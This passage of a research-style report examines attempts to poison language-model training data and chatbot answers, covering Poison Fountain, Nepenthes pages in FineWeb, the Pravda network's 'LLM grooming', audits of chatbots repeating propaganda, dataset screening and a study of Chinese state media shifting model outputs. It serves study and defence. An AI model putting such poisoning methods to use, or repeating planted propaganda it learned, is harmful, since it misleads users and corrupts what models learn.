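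Comparing these 14 documents with the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment would probably overstate the project's effectiveness. Those 250 documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated mistakes, which would be more likely to lower a model's general quality. Halder and colleagues' theory relates that kind of damage to the poisoned share of the training text, and 14 documents are a negligible share of any modern corpus.

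The companies' own crawlers, the project's real target, may have collected far more, but their operators don't publish what they store. Searching a dataset for known samples would probably also miss most of the output, because the service rarely gives the same response twice. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, and there is no good evidence that it has changed a released one. Supporters in the project's Reddit forum, where the developer wrote more than half of the posts, were more confident, with 39.5% of discussions including a claim that the poison works and 16.3% including doubts.

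### A page of nonsense in FineWeb

The clearest trace of hostile text in a released dataset comes from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a popular pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. One sentence on the page starts with the Red Sox playing the Dutch and ends with the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

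Common Crawl captured 36 pages of the maze in the months the team searched, and FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of such pages, so one surviving page is about as many as expected. The page confirms that hostile text can get from a website into a released dataset without anyone's approval. But it could hardly affect a model, and the tool is mainly meant to slow crawlers down, not to change what models learn.

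Activists have had more visible success with search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false information for AI systems to pick up. At one point, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries draw on current web pages, so the error probably did not come from training.

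### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a more serious candidate because it publishes much more. In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 coordinated websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many European languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing their own articles. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

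Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reports that one of them has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network's content appeared to be written for chatbots rather than people, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming". *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) cites a talk in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI".

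The talk is good evidence that someone close to the Russian government had the idea, but it doesn't establish why the network's operators publish what they do. Translating and republishing articles is cheap, and propagandists may want to impress whoever pays them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

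The dispute is mostly about whether the network has had any effect. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. They reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise this audit for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules. They also argue that its questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, putting every question to each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the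 link to support a false claim.

All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, for instance about 13 supposed biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot that searches for them may find only the propaganda.

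### Why the tests disagree

Later tests have produced both better and worse results.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on well-known and obscure claims | Four chatbots supported the claims 5% of the time |
| Huo, August 2026 | 30 questions based on foreign propaganda | Six chatbots mostly debunked the claims |
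| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Two models repeated the claims about 70% of the time |

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. The chatbots were better than search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, one question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

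*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that monitors disinformation, gives results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search. It covers only subjects that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream news did not. About 70% of each model's answers repeated a pro-Kremlin claim, including answers that then questioned it. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated one, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers.

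Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the choice of questions and from what counts as repeating a claim. Chatbots seem to handle famous falsehoods well and obscure ones badly. Data voids would explain this, but so would grooming, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects with little competing text. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also treats the two explanations as compatible, attributing some false answers to widely copied stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But publishing everything is also an easy way to fill voids without having to find them first.

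### Answers that come from a web search

Even if the network caused a false answer, the claim may have reached the chatbot through web search rather than training. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

Propaganda pages are easy to find through web searches. *SWARM* (2026) collected search results on twenty Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, using both neutral and slanted queries. About 15% of the pages in the final dataset came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda.

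Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source of a chatbot's claim. GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and in one answer Mistral said it had, as of August 2026. Russian state media had first made the claim on July 19, almost certainly too late for it to be in the model's training data. The same applies to the most recent stories in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, which dated from February, only weeks before the results came out. The oldest stories in the audit dated from 2022, so a chatbot could have learned those in training, found them in a search, or both.

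Citations are a less reliable guide to where a false claim came from. A model that had learned the claim in training could repeat it without a link, so the number of links to Pravda mostly measures the effect of search. Alyukov and colleagues also asked for a list of sources with every answer, which probably encouraged the chatbots to search. Search doesn't always produce links either. Claude searched in two ways during GDI's test, and only one produced citations.

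The results for Gemini in the study by Alyukov and colleagues are harder to attribute to search. Going by the reported percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It might have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or guessed "yes". The researchers say they can't fully rule out invented answers, but they think them unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes.

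Researchers could improve the test by turning off web search and adding a control. They could ask a model to assess 100 false claims that the network published before the model's training cutoff, along with 100 similar claims invented for the test. If the model accepted 12 of the published claims and 11 of the invented ones, its mistakes would probably be guesses. If it accepted 30 of the published claims and 11 of the invented ones, it had probably learned some of the published claims in training, either from the network or from the sources it copies.

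A model without search could also do worse than one with search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets told OpenAI's training crawler not to visit their sites, and that fewer blocked the crawler that fetches pages for users. Propaganda sites meant to influence AI have no reason to block either crawler. The data voids in a model's training data may therefore be larger than those on the live web.

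### What developers disclose about screening

Developers could settle part of the dispute by publishing how much text from the network they had collected and removed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, gives a rare account of such screening. The model's developers removed pages from sites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and from other sites known for disinformation. They regard compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation, not a research decision.

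The developers filtered Russian-language text more strictly, by topic as well as by site. In Russia, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages on the war mostly give the government's view, whether or not anyone wrote them for AI. The developers knew of no one who had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

The model's developers don't know how well the filter worked. They did no formal tests for political bias, and training a comparison model without the filter would have been too expensive. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. They also accept that strict filtering may have removed forums and other places where ordinary Russians talk, and with them some knowledge of Russian society.

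Blocking a list of sites also doesn't remove the same text from other sites. The Pravda network copies its articles from elsewhere, so many of the originals could remain in the data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources, and developers are unlikely to block Wikipedia. GDI's small test of a blocklist for web search also suggests that blocking sites has a limited effect. Excluding 191 sites removed them almost completely from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed, at 10 and 13 out of 34.

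TildeOpen is a small project by commercial standards. Large commercial developers generally don't publish the details of their filters, so outsiders can't tell whether they remove the same sites, or whether they look for poison from unknown sources.

### Chinese state media, from dataset to chatbot

The strongest evidence that a powerful group has influenced released models through public text comes from a study of Chinese state media, not of a planted dataset. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced government-scripted and government-curated articles from the web to the answers of commercial models.

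They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public multilingual dataset, with collections of these articles, looking for shared sequences of five words. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. An auditor who looked only at the overall share could easily have underestimated how much of the text on Chinese politics came from the state.

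The team then checked whether commercial models had learned this text. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. This is better evidence of what a model was trained on than its opinions are, because a model without web search is very unlikely to reproduce an unusual phrase it has never seen.

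To test the effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. When nine people compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

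The experiment with Llama shows that state media can cause such a shift, but not how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media. Those 6,400 documents came at the end of pretraining, rather than mixed in with trillions of tokens of other text. Chinese and English texts also differ in many other ways. For instance, people who censor themselves write more favourably about the government without copying state media.

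This also may not count as poisoning, because the Chinese government has controlled its press since long before language models existed, and most of these articles were presumably meant for human readers. But the same text would have the same effect if someone had published it for models to learn from, and Waight and colleagues conclude that governments now have more reason to do so.

Researchers could study the Pravda network in the same way, by looking for its articles in open datasets, asking models without web search to complete distinctive sentences from them, and continuing to train an open model with and without the articles. For now, observation provides evidence of motive and opportunity that laboratory experiments can't. People openly try to poison training data, propagandists talk about changing AI, and crawlers collect their text. It is much harder to show that any of this has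 changed a released model, because the developers have most of the evidence.
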